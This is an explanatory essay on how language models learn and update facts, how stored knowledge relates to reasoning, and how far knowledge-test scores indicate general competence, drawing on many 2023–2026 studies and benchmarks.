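Outdated knowledge is hardest to notice when a question isn't about recent events. Pęzik and colleagues asked a Llama model whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood called for action. The EU had adopted that level as its limit in February 2024, but the model applied older, less protective American limits without any warning.

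### Training on new facts

The obvious way to teach a trained model new facts is fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They had a Google model answer each question 170 times, with varied prompts, and counted a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. Then they fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts. It learned the unknown ones much more slowly, and as it learned them it began to make mistakes about other facts, roughly in proportion to the number learned. After 50 passes through a set of only unknown facts, it got 55.8% right on a test of facts it had previously known reliably. When the researchers stopped early, before it had learned most of the new facts, it got 95.6% right.

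One explanation is that this training teaches a model to guess, because it rewards answers that the model has no basis for. Another is that the new facts use up space. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found evidence for a third, interference between similar names. They taught a small Qwen model the countries of invented places. Some had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" (Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". After a million new facts, accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points when the invented names resembled real ones, but by no more than 4 points when they were codes. The model learned all the new facts in both cases, so neither guessing nor lack of space can explain the difference.

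The picture of keys and values in a model's layers suggests why. In the researchers' simplified version, each subject has a key k, and each answer y has a direction u<sub>y</sub>. One training step on a new fact with answer a changes the score of answer y for an old subject by

η · ⟨u<sub>y</sub>, u<sub>a</sub> − ū⟩ · ⟨k<sub>new</sub>, k<sub>old</sub>⟩,

where η is the size of the step and ū is the average direction of the model's current predictions. The last factor is the overlap between the two keys. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore pushes Milan towards Greece too, while a code has little overlap with Milan and hardly affects it. With 10,000 facts, the damage rose steadily from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the invented names became more like real ones.

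Kaplan and colleagues were able to prevent most of this forgetting. Ordinary fine-tuning on 8,000 real but unknown facts, mixed with as many known ones, lowered the model's score on old facts by about 15 points. They then used self-distillation, which penalises the model when its predictions move away from those of a frozen earlier copy. The drop shrank to about 2 points, and the model learned almost as many new facts. When they trained only the attention layers, it learned just 1% of the new facts, which is further evidence that the feed-forward layers store most of the facts. The researchers acknowledge that some of the "lost" facts may still be in the weights, and that only the model's ability to retrieve them may be damaged.

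Replacing a fact seems to be riskier than adding one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, trained four models on false replacements, such as Lyon for the capital of France, and tested facts connected to the changed ones through shared people, places or things. After training, the models gave wrong answers for about 36% of the connected facts they had known. Errors were most common for facts whose answers also appeared in many other facts, although popular facts are normally the easiest to recall. Similar spelling explained few of the errors. Interference could still be the cause, because the keys of two subjects can overlap even when their names look nothing alike.

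Results are better when developers resume pretraining on a large amount of ordinary text. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) did this in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* with six open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, using web pages collected after each model's cutoff. The models gained between 1.2 and 6.4 points on multiple-choice questions about later news, and their average score on 13 general tests hardly changed. Most also improved on older news, probably because 60% to 70% of the web addresses in the new crawls had appeared in earlier ones, so the training repeated some old material.

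The averages combine gains and losses on individual questions. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model newly got 11.8% of the later questions right, but got 6.0% wrong that it had previously answered correctly. Lucky guesses must account for some of the changes in both directions. A gain of a few points is modest for up to 16 months of web pages, though only about 1% of the questions came from articles in the higher-quality training set.

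### A new prime minister

Retraining is an expensive way to correct one fact, so researchers have tried to change facts individually. Meng and colleagues overwrote part of a feed-forward layer, and the model almost always gave the new answer. But changing one fact should also change others that depend on it. *MQuAKE* (2023) uses the example of changing the British prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak and then asking who is married to the prime minister. The table extends the example.

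| Question | Before the edit | Correct after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the British prime minister? | Boris Johnson | Rishi Sunak |
| Who is married to the British prime minister? | Carrie Johnson | Akshata Murty |
| Which constituency does the prime minister represent? | Uxbridge and South Ruislip | Richmond (Yorks) |
| Who is married to Boris Johnson? | Carrie Johnson | Carrie Johnson |

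An edit should change the second and third answers without anyone teaching them to the model, and it should leave the fourth unchanged. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) named these further changes ripple effects and found that the leading editing methods often failed to produce them.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) reports that three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters could state a changed fact 97% to 100% of the time after fine-tuning on it. Without thinking, they correctly answered only about 30% of the two-step questions that depended on that fact. They had scored 51% to 54% on the same two-step chains with their original knowledge, so these questions were already hard for them, but their accuracy fell further after the update.

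To name the prime minister's spouse, a model first has to represent the prime minister internally and then look up the spouse. Shi found that the second step starts using this representation in the early-to-middle layers. Fine-tuning mainly changes the model's final output, so the model can output "Sunak" while the second step still uses a representation closer to Johnson. When Shi replaced that representation with the one the model forms when it processes the new name, accuracy on a fill-in version of the questions rose in one model from between 21% and 28% to about 55%. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) spread the new fact over several layers, which raised two-step accuracy for Meng and colleagues' method by 15.5 points, roughly doubling it.

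Shi then added this target to the training, and the models correctly answered 62% to 71% of the dependent questions, more than they had with their original knowledge. This is an advance on the ripple problem, but the side effects remain large. After an update, a model got wrong 34% to 54% of the facts of the same kind that it had known before. For example, after learning of one country's new prime minister, it might get other countries' leaders wrong. Plain fine-tuning was worse, at 58% to 74%.

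*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that edited models often return to the outdated fact while they reason, so a model can't reliably get round the problem by writing down "Sunak" and then looking up his wife. After 100 edits, most methods had also reduced accuracy on reasoning tests almost to zero, although one, AlphaEdit, largely preserved it.

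### Keeping notes instead

In the 2023 study of ripple effects, putting the new fact in the prompt worked better than any change to the weights. Agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, use this approach on a larger scale. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (2026) divides their memory into four parts: storing information, extracting what to store, retrieving it and maintaining it.

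Suppose a doctor mentions on Monday that the hospital now prefers doxycycline for chest infections, except in pregnancy. The software saves a note in a file, and when a related question comes up on Thursday, it has to find the note and put it in the model's context window. The fact only has to be mentioned once to outlast the conversation, anyone can read or correct the note, and saving it doesn't damage the model's weights. But if the software left the exception out of the note, the exception is lost. If Thursday's question doesn't lead the software to the note, the model answers without it. And if the hospital changes its policy again, the file may contain two contradictory notes. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) introduces a test of whether agents stop using notes that later conversations have made invalid.

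No memory design works well in every setting. *EvoMemBench* (2026) compared 15 memory methods and found them "still far from a general solution". Putting the whole history in a long context window was often about as good as using these methods. Notes helped most when the current context lacked something the task needed.

A model can record methods as well as facts in a file. In an experiment from *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), an agent kept a file of advice drawn from its earlier attempts at email tasks. Its success rate on three-step tasks rose from 32.4% to 46.5%, but it still failed nearly all ten-step tasks.

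### When the document and the weights disagree

A note about a new prime minister is useful only if the model follows the note instead of what it learned in training. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, measured how often five models do this. Each model answered 450 questions, mostly about creative works, after reading a sentence with a false answer, such as the wrong director of a film. In a second condition, the model first gave its own answer and then read the sentence, presented as a new source that disagreed. In a third, with 100 questions, the model was told to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer.

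| Model | Document alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

The results in the first column are good news for anyone who wants to update a model, but they also show a risk, because every one of these sentences was false. Models switched less often on well-known facts. After giving its own answer, GPT-5.5 switched 94.6% of the time on the most obscure subjects and 71.0% on the most famous. DeepSeek switched 53.4% of the time, and in about a quarter of cases it gave neither its own answer nor the one it was shown.

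Earlier studies disagreed about how often models keep a stored answer when a document contradicts it. In a 2021 study, models kept their stored answer about 47% of the time, while in a 2024 study they followed the document about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap to the documents, since the first study swapped a name in an existing passage, which left clues that something was wrong, and the second used fluent new text. The models in the first study were also several years older, which may explain some of the difference.

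### How far is this from human learning?

Researchers in continual learning try to build systems that keep acquiring knowledge and skills without losing old ones. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compared eight methods, mostly on one Qwen model with 8 billion parameters. In the test closest to everyday learning, the model had to learn three rounds of facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, while retaining the facts that hadn't changed.

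None of the methods learned changed facts well while preserving unchanged ones. The best score on changed facts was only 0.24 out of 1, from a method that rewrites the model's instructions, which also lowered the score on unchanged facts from 0.32 to 0.26. A form of self-distillation cut the score on unchanged facts from about 0.30 to 0.15. Kaplan and colleagues had much better results with a similar technique, probably because their new facts mostly filled gaps in the model's knowledge, whereas here each one had to replace an older answer that the technique was helping to preserve. Reinforcement learning came closest to balancing learning and retention, but its average gain was 1.6 points. It did badly on a different task, predicting share prices from company reports, where the rewards were noisy.

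None of these studies gave people the same facts to learn, so they don't measure the remaining gap between models and people, though it still looks wide. Resumed pretraining can bring a model broadly up to date, but it needs billions of tokens. A note works after one mention, but only when the software retrieves it. Shi's method comes nearest to making a new fact as usable as an old one, but it damages many related facts, whereas a person who learns the name of a new prime minister doesn't forget who governs France. Nearly all the training experiments used models with 31 billion parameters or fewer. Larger models may have less interference, though the smallest model in Zhang and colleagues' tests resisted the spread of errors best.

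## Does knowing more make a system better at reasoning?

Small models have become much better at mathematics and programming over the past three years, even though adding facts to them is hard. This suggests that reasoning does not grow directly out of stored facts. But nobody can work out whether clarithromycin is safe to take with a new drug without knowing something about both. A system may therefore need facts to reason, even if learning more of them does not always make it reason better.

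### Reasoning fits into ever smaller models

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, proposed a measure they call capability density. They trained a family of small reference models and fitted a curve, S = f(N), for how a model's test score S rises with its number of parameters N. For any other model M, they then calculated how large a reference model would have to be to match its score, and divided that by M's real size:

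ρ(M) = f<sup>−1</sup>(S<sub>M</sub>) / N<sub>M</sub>

A model with 3 billion parameters that scores as well as a reference model with 6 billion has a density of 2. The scores came from five tests: two of programming, one of mathematics, one of logic and similar puzzles, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Across 29 open models, the highest density grew exponentially by about 0.7% a day, doubling about every 99 days. MiniCPM, with 2.4 billion parameters, matched a model almost three times its size released four months earlier.

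The journal version, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025, covers 51 models and puts the doubling time at 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports a similar trend among models that run on a MacBook Pro, whose best score on Artificial Analysis' general index rose from 10 to 47 in 24 months. MMLU and the index both mix questions of fact with tests of other abilities, so neither shows whether models have also become more efficient at storing facts.

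### Recall still depends on size

Bojie Li of Pine AI wrote *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* to find out whether knowing more makes a system better at reasoning. For years he had asked each new model about a hacking contest at his university. In May 2024, GPT-4o's answer was right that the contest existed, but the challenge names it gave were made up. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real ones.

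His test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, with 200 in each. The tiers are based on the answers of six models, from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question belongs in the fourth tier, for example, if the fourth model answers it correctly and the third doesn't. The seventh tier contains questions all six got wrong. Most of the harder questions ask either for a detail such as the year a museum opened, or for the field of a little-known computer scientist and one piece of evidence, such as a paper or a co-author.

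Li left out questions that a model could answer by applying a rule. Reasoning might narrow a founding year to between 1500 and 2025, but picking the right one still takes about nine bits of information, which the model must have stored. A procedure like long division, once learned, works for any number of problems.

After removing 89 ambiguous questions, Li fitted a line to the scores of 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters:

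accuracy = α log<sub>10</sub> N + β

Each tenfold increase in parameters added 15.9 percentage points to scores, and size alone accounted for 91% of the variation in them. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, size accounted for only 52% of the variation among the 30 models with published results.

Li then added release dates to the analysis, using 100 open models from September 2023 to June 2026. If the Densing Law held for facts, models of a given size should gain about 1.3 points a month. The measured gain was 0.13 points a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33, so there may have been no gain. In a similar calculation, models of a given size gained 2.0 points a month on GPQA Diamond but only 0.03 on the factual test SimpleQA. The SimpleQA figure comes from only ten models, and for these comparisons Li had to use scores that developers had chosen to publish.

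A model's recall of a fact seems to depend mostly on how often the training text states it. Citation counts explained only about a third of the differences in how often models recognised a researcher. Every model recognised Tri Dao, who has about 3,000 citations, presumably because so many web pages mention FlashAttention, software he created. Among well-known institutions and places, models got the name right 73% of the time but the founding year only 47%. Every text about a famous bridge includes its name, but few mention when it opened, and a model can't make up for that by reasoning well.

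### How far to trust the probes

Li built the first version with a coding agent in about four days. It attracted attention mainly for estimating the size of closed models, including 9.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran the analysis and found that the code raised negative scores to zero, contrary to the paper's description. They also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong. Fixing both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion, which they don't consider reliable either. Li agreed that the method can't yet size closed models, and his revised version gives a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion for GPT-5.5.

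The finding about time held up much better. Sturb and LawrenceC repeated the analysis with adjustments for developer and model family, without the thinking versions, and under both ways of scoring. The monthly change always stayed within 0.4 points of zero. They point out that this refutes the Densing Law only for obscure facts, which the law was never meant to cover.

The flat trend in recall is better established than Li's explanation for it. He argues that information theory sets a minimum number of bits for each fact, so better training can't pack more facts into the same parameters. But this only limits how many facts a model can hold, and ordinary models may be well below that limit. If they are, recall could have stayed flat because developers focused on code and mathematics rather than obscure facts such as museum opening dates. A developer who prioritized those facts could then still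 improve recall without adding parameters.

### More thinking with the same weights

A model's stored facts stay the same when it is allowed to think for longer, so comparing its answers with little and a lot of thinking helps separate reasoning from knowledge. In *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined ten science tests into one suite and picked out 1,260 questions that o3-mini or o4-mini got wrong with little thinking and right with a lot. People who checked a sample of the wrong answers attributed 90% of them to insufficient reasoning rather than missing knowledge.

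GPT-5 was not used to choose the questions. Raising its effort from low to high increased its score by 3.0 points on the whole suite and by 12.2 points on the selected questions. On Li's obscure facts, switching from no thinking to thinking raised its score by only 0.7 points, from 75.8% to 76.5%. The comparison is rough, because the settings differ and thinking can help a model recall stored facts, but a gap of that size would be hard to explain by recall alone.

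OpenAI's more expensive "Pro" versions, which use more computation for each answer, fit the same pattern. In three of four cases, they scored about one point higher than the ordinary version on the probes.

### Storing facts and using them

In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) separated knowledge from reasoning more cleanly by using models that pass each token through the same layers several times instead of the usual once. Because each pass reuses the same weights, the model can do more computation without having more parameters to store facts in.

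They first measured storage with invented biographies, as Allen-Zhu and Li had done. Models with 1 to 40 million parameters stored about two bits per parameter, whether they looped or not.

Then they tested knowledge manipulation, their term for combining stored pieces of knowledge to get an answer. One task was nested arithmetic in which numbers wrap around at 23, so that 20 + 5 makes 2. The models had to answer without writing out any steps. The task requires only a few simple facts, and the difficulty comes from applying them in the right order. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the longest expressions at three levels of difficulty.

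| Model | 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, used once | 75.4 | 29.8 | 11.0 |
| 3 layers, used four times | 97.9 | 95.8 | 92.2 |
| 12 separate layers, used once | 93.6 | 94.4 | 34.8 |

The first two models have the same number of parameters, so storage can't account for the difference between them. The third does as much computation as the second and has parameters for about four times as many layers, but it did worse. Zhu and colleagues suspect that reusing layers makes it easier to learn a procedure that repeats.

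Looped models also needed fewer examples to learn three-step questions about invented people, such as who is the teacher of the instructor of someone's friend. An ordinary model may identify the friend only after passing the layers that store who the friend's instructor is. A looped model goes through those layers again, so it can still retrieve that fact.

On MMLU, a looped model's accuracy in elementary mathematics rose from 31% after one loop to 79% after four, and in formal logic from 24% to 58%. In "global facts" it rose only from 36% to 39%. Zhu and colleagues take this as confirmation that looping helps reasoning and not storage, but other subjects fit that pattern less well. World religions rose from 42% to 73% and European history from 50% to 80%, while abstract algebra gained only nine points. The model was also trained with four loops, so stopping it after one may impair all its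 abilities, including recall, which makes the small controlled experiments better evidence than MMLU.

### Reasoning needs facts to work on

A model may still reason poorly about a subject it knows nothing about. *FinEval-KR* (2025) tested this with finance problems by putting the key knowledge in the prompt and then removing it step by step. Accuracy fell by about 28% for both GPT-4o and a much smaller Qwen model. The paper concludes that knowledge is necessary for this kind of reasoning but not sufficient, since the two models still performed differently when given the same help.

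Li and colleagues found that missing knowledge can matter more than weak reasoning. They used DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, to extract individual facts from the written reasoning of various models. When they added these facts to the questions, ordinary models beat their reasoning-trained versions by 10% or more. The reasoning-trained versions also improved when given the same facts.

This result is easy to over-read, because whoever supplies exactly the four facts a problem requires has already done part of the reasoning by deciding what is relevant. Similarly, the team found that facts taken from a reasoning model's working helped the ordinary version even when it already knew them. The ordinary version apparently had trouble producing the right facts on its own, and it's not obvious whether that is a failure of recall or of reasoning.

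The opposite failure, in which a model has the facts and still reasons badly, is also well documented. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) found that six models had the medical knowledge needed for clinical problems but drew fluent, badly structured conclusions from it. In *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (2026), some models took in every fact they were given and then combined them incorrectly. The two studies establish that a model can fail in this way. The clinical study goes further, presenting the gap as a fundamental limitation that scale alone won't close. That is too strong a conclusion to draw from six models from 2025 or earlier, especially since later systems have improved through changes in training as well as in size.

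### Learning procedures from text

A model has to learn how to reason from somewhere, and most of what it learns comes from text. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, investigated which documents it learns from. The direct way would be to remove a document, retrain the model and see whether its answers change, but nobody can afford to do that for millions of documents. They used a method that estimates the change instead:

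influence of document x = −∇f<sup>T</sup> H<sup>−1</sup> ∇L(x)

Here L(x) is the model's prediction error on the document, f is the log-probability of the model's answer, and H describes how the total training error curves as the parameters vary. Roughly, −H<sup>−1</sup>∇L(x) estimates how the parameters would shift if the document counted for slightly more in training, and ∇f measures how that shift would change f.

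Ruis and colleagues applied this to two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and 5 million documents from their pretraining text. They used 40 factual questions, such as the height of Mount Everest, and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line. For each question, they looked at the 500 most influential documents. The answers to factual questions appeared in those documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. The answers to mathematical questions almost never did, even when they occurred elsewhere in the sample.

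A document that helped a model find one slope usually helped it find other slopes, while each factual question depended on its own set of documents. Many of the documents that strongly influenced the slope answers showed how to do the calculation, in a formula or in code. The models seem to have learned a method from many worked examples and then applied it to new numbers.

The evidence covers only easy mathematics and a small sample of the training text, and the influence scores are approximations. But in these cases the models were using a procedure they had learned from text. They were not finding the solved problem in memory and copying out the answer, which is a common suspicion about how models "reason".

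Developers have since tried to use this distinction. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) trains models on abstract, structured data before they see ordinary text, which improved what they later learned from language, code and mathematics. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) collects procedures from earlier reasoning, stores them outside the model and retrieves suitable ones while the model is reasoning, without changing its weights. This made several open models better at mathematics, science and coding. Better recall can therefore improve reasoning, provided the model is recalling how to do something.

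In *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how much of a model's training should go to facts and how much to worked reasoning. They used a miniature world with 64 things and 8 relations, which makes 512 facts. The training data included every fact on its own, but some facts never appeared in a worked chain of steps. They tested whether the model could still use those facts in a chain. Training on a mixture of single facts and worked chains gave better results than training on either alone.

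For longer chains, the best training mixture generally contained more single facts, not more training on reasoning as the researchers had expected. They think this is because long chains use up the training budget while covering few facts. The model had only one layer, so the exact proportions won't carry over to a large system. But in experiments with ordinary language and mathematical text, the best mixture also depended on how complex the reasoning was and how many facts it covered.

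### When a remembered answer looks like reasoning

A test question is contaminated if it was already in a model's training text. An audit of 513 MMLU questions with six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, found signs of contamination in 13.8% of the questions. It estimated that contamination raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, depending on the category. When the auditors reworded a sample of 100 questions to refer to things indirectly instead of naming them, accuracy fell by 7 points on average and by almost 20 in law and ethics. Some of that drop may have occurred because the new wording was harder to understand. Contamination on this scale would inflate a score but would not account for most of it.

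A related problem can occur when a chatbot is given an altered version of a familiar puzzle. In an old riddle, a boy and his father are in a car crash, the father dies, and the surgeon says, "I can't operate, he's my son." The surgeon is the boy's mother. When the riddle is changed to say outright that the surgeon is the boy's father, some chatbots have still replied that the surgeon is the mother. They are giving the answer to the famous version, but this mistake doesn't show that they can't reason about a problem they have never met.

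Research problems make it harder to tell reasoning from retrieval, because nobody can simply change the numbers and test the system again. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website listing these problems, objected that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found papers in which other mathematicians had already solved them. Weil deleted the post. People had mistaken a successful search for reasoning, though the search was still useful because Bloom had missed those papers.

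A dispute that began in September 2026 remains unresolved. Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse anyone of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had played a larger part in guiding the search than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them.

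If Anthropic is right, the Copenhagen conversations couldn't have reached the agents through their weights. The agents might have made the finding themselves, which is quite possible when two groups search the same public databases, or people might have pointed them towards it. The enzyme system looks the same in every case. A complete record of the agents' instructions would help to tell these possibilities apart, as would repeating the search with a model whose training ended before the Copenhagen team first used Claude. Until someone does this, the discovery is weak evidence about how well Claude reasons, even if the enzymes turn out to be important.

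### Problems with no answer to remember

The clearest way to rule out recall is to use a problem that nobody has solved. In November 2026, AI produced its most famous result of this kind so far by proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem about the shapes of four-dimensional spaces. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* reports that the main result has a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

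Bloom's objection about the Erdős problems doesn't apply here. A solution to a minor problem can go unnoticed in an old journal, but the Riemann hypothesis has carried a million-dollar prize since 2000, and specialists would have noticed a proof. The systems surely recalled many known theorems and techniques, as any mathematician would, but they still had to find an argument that wasn't in any text.

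ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning on a smaller scale, with puzzles that require hardly any knowledge. Each one is like a simple video game without instructions, and the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments, while the leading models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test. The difference shows that scores depend on the software around a model as well as the model itself. Even 70.3% is far above what any model scored in the spring, and Claude Fable 5.2, from a different company, scored 79% with the standard setup.

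Researchers learned this by testing the systems on reasoning problems, and nobody could have predicted it from measurements of recall. On the original AA-Omniscience questions, the accuracy of OpenAI's best model rose by only about six points between April and September 2026. On Li's probes, GPT-4.1, which answers without thinking, scored 77%, while the later GPT-5.4 scored 72%, though it may have lost some points by abstaining. A user who relied on these scores to choose between the two for a hard mathematics problem would have picked the wrong model.

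## What does a high score on a knowledge test say about general competence?

The best models outscore specialists on many tests of what specialists know, but a high score may be weaker evidence of general competence in a model than in a person. A person who knows as much as a heart specialist can usually also question a patient, notice what the patient has left out and decide what to do first. There are reasons to doubt that a model with the same knowledge can do these things too.

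### Why knowledge is a good sign in people

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Someone with a large vocabulary will probably be better than average at unfamiliar puzzles. Psychologists study these connections with factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few common factors behind many correlated scores. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes a hierarchy by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, with more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom, 16 broad ones in the middle and general intelligence at the top. General knowledge and long-term memory are among the broad abilities.

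Knowledge seems to be one of the better signs of general ability. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) suggests weighting abilities partly by how strongly each correlates with general intelligence in people. Its example gives knowledge a weight of 13%, just below reasoning at 14%.

People also need years to learn thousands of facts about drugs. A doctor spends many of those years in hospitals, and also learns there how to examine people and recognise who is getting worse. A licensing exam tests only some of what doctors learn, but it works as a filter because hardly anyone can pass it without having learned much of the rest.

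A model learns medical facts from text alone, without working on a ward. Its exam score still measures medical knowledge but, unlike a human candidate's score, doesn't show that the rest of a doctor's training took place. The model may have picked up some of the other skills, since case reports describe how doctors question patients and developers can train for such skills directly, but those skills need separate tests.

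### Do AI abilities also rise together?

The opposing view is that AI systems' scores on different tests are correlated too, so a model that knows more will usually be better at other things. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Ilić and Gignac and by Ren and colleagues, which found that many AI abilities correlate highly with the amount of computation used in pretraining. A model pretrained with more computation is therefore generally better at most things.

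Bojie Li's results on obscure facts allow a rough estimate of how strongly recall and general competence might be connected. Model size accounted for 91% of the variation in recall and 52% of the variation in scores on GPQA Diamond, a science test. The correlations with size are the square roots of these figures, about 0.95 and 0.72. If size were the only thing linking the two scores, the correlation between them would be about 0.95 × 0.72 = 0.69. Recall would then account for a little under half of the variation in science scores, which is a strong connection by the standards of psychology.

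But Li's models ranged from tiny to very large, and a correlation across such a range is weak evidence about models of similar strength. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* describes a study in *Nature Medicine* in which Gemini had the highest score on US medical licensing questions, 97.4%, but GPT led in open-ended health conversations, with 88.0% to Gemini's 79.3%. A hospital choosing between the two by exam score would have picked the one that scored lower in conversation.

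A correlation between two abilities also shows only that models better at one tend to be better at the other. It doesn't show how good any model is at either. If every new model improved at both recalling drug facts and questioning patients, the two abilities would correlate almost perfectly, even if they all remained far worse than a junior doctor at questioning patients.

Passing tests of the component skills also does not guarantee success on the task that combines them. *Physics Knowledge in Frontier Models* (2025) tested whether models could predict what would happen in simple physical scenes. It also used five subtests to check the perception and knowledge that the task seemed to require. Models that passed all five were hardly more accurate, and sometimes less accurate, than those that failed some. The models may have used shortcuts, or the subtests may have measured the wrong things.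 In either case, the subtest results did not predict performance on the whole task.

### Ten scores instead of one

Hendrycks and colleagues score each ability separately, so they don't have to infer one from another. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they measure it by adapting tests designed for people. The table shows the full profiles, with each ability worth ten points.

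| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Someone who judged GPT-4 by its general knowledge would have expected a total score of around 80. On retrieval, both models earned four of the six points for producing ideas and words fluently, but none of the four for avoiding hallucinations. A sample hallucination question is how Napoleon won his South African campaign, which never took place.

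Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for workarounds in which a strong ability makes up for a weak one. For example, developers put long histories in the context window because the model can't store new experiences, and add web search because its recall is unreliable. The researchers warn that such workarounds can give a brittle illusion of general ability. The warning seems right for storage, since a long context takes a lot of computation and has a limit. It is less convincing for search, since doctors also look up doses and aren't considered less competent for doing so.

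The total has attracted more criticism than the profile. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to simple averaging because a high score can hide a zero. With a geometric mean, (x<sub>1</sub> × x<sub>2</sub> × … × x<sub>n</sub>)<sup>1/n</sup>, a single score near zero pulls the whole result towards zero. GPT-5's retrieval score falls from 40 out of 100 with a weighted average to 0.3 with a weighted geometric mean. That is too low, since a model that recalls many facts but hallucinates is still much more useful than one that recalls nothing.

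*From Checklists to Clusters* objects to weighting all abilities equally. Its illustrative weights favor the abilities that people most associate with intelligence. These models are good at those abilities, so GPT-5's total would rise from 57 to about 64, and GPT-4's from 27 to about 30. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights would be reasonable, and that a model with a total of 90 but no memory storage would still have a form of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile with the total.

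The profile is also more than a year old, so some of it is probably out of date. GPT-6 Astra gave far fewer wrong answers than GPT-5 on the original AA-Omniscience questions, so a zero for avoiding hallucinations may no longer be fair.

### What happened when the public asked for medical advice

The best evidence that knowledge can fail to help comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026), which reports an experiment with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a 20-year-old student who gets a sudden, severe headache. Each participant imagined being the patient, listed possible causes and chose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to consult one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to use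 whatever they normally would, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

The models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time when researchers gave them the full scenarios, but participants who used the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high as those participants' odds, which works out to a rate of roughly 45%. Participants with a model chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

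| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Named one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right action, given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

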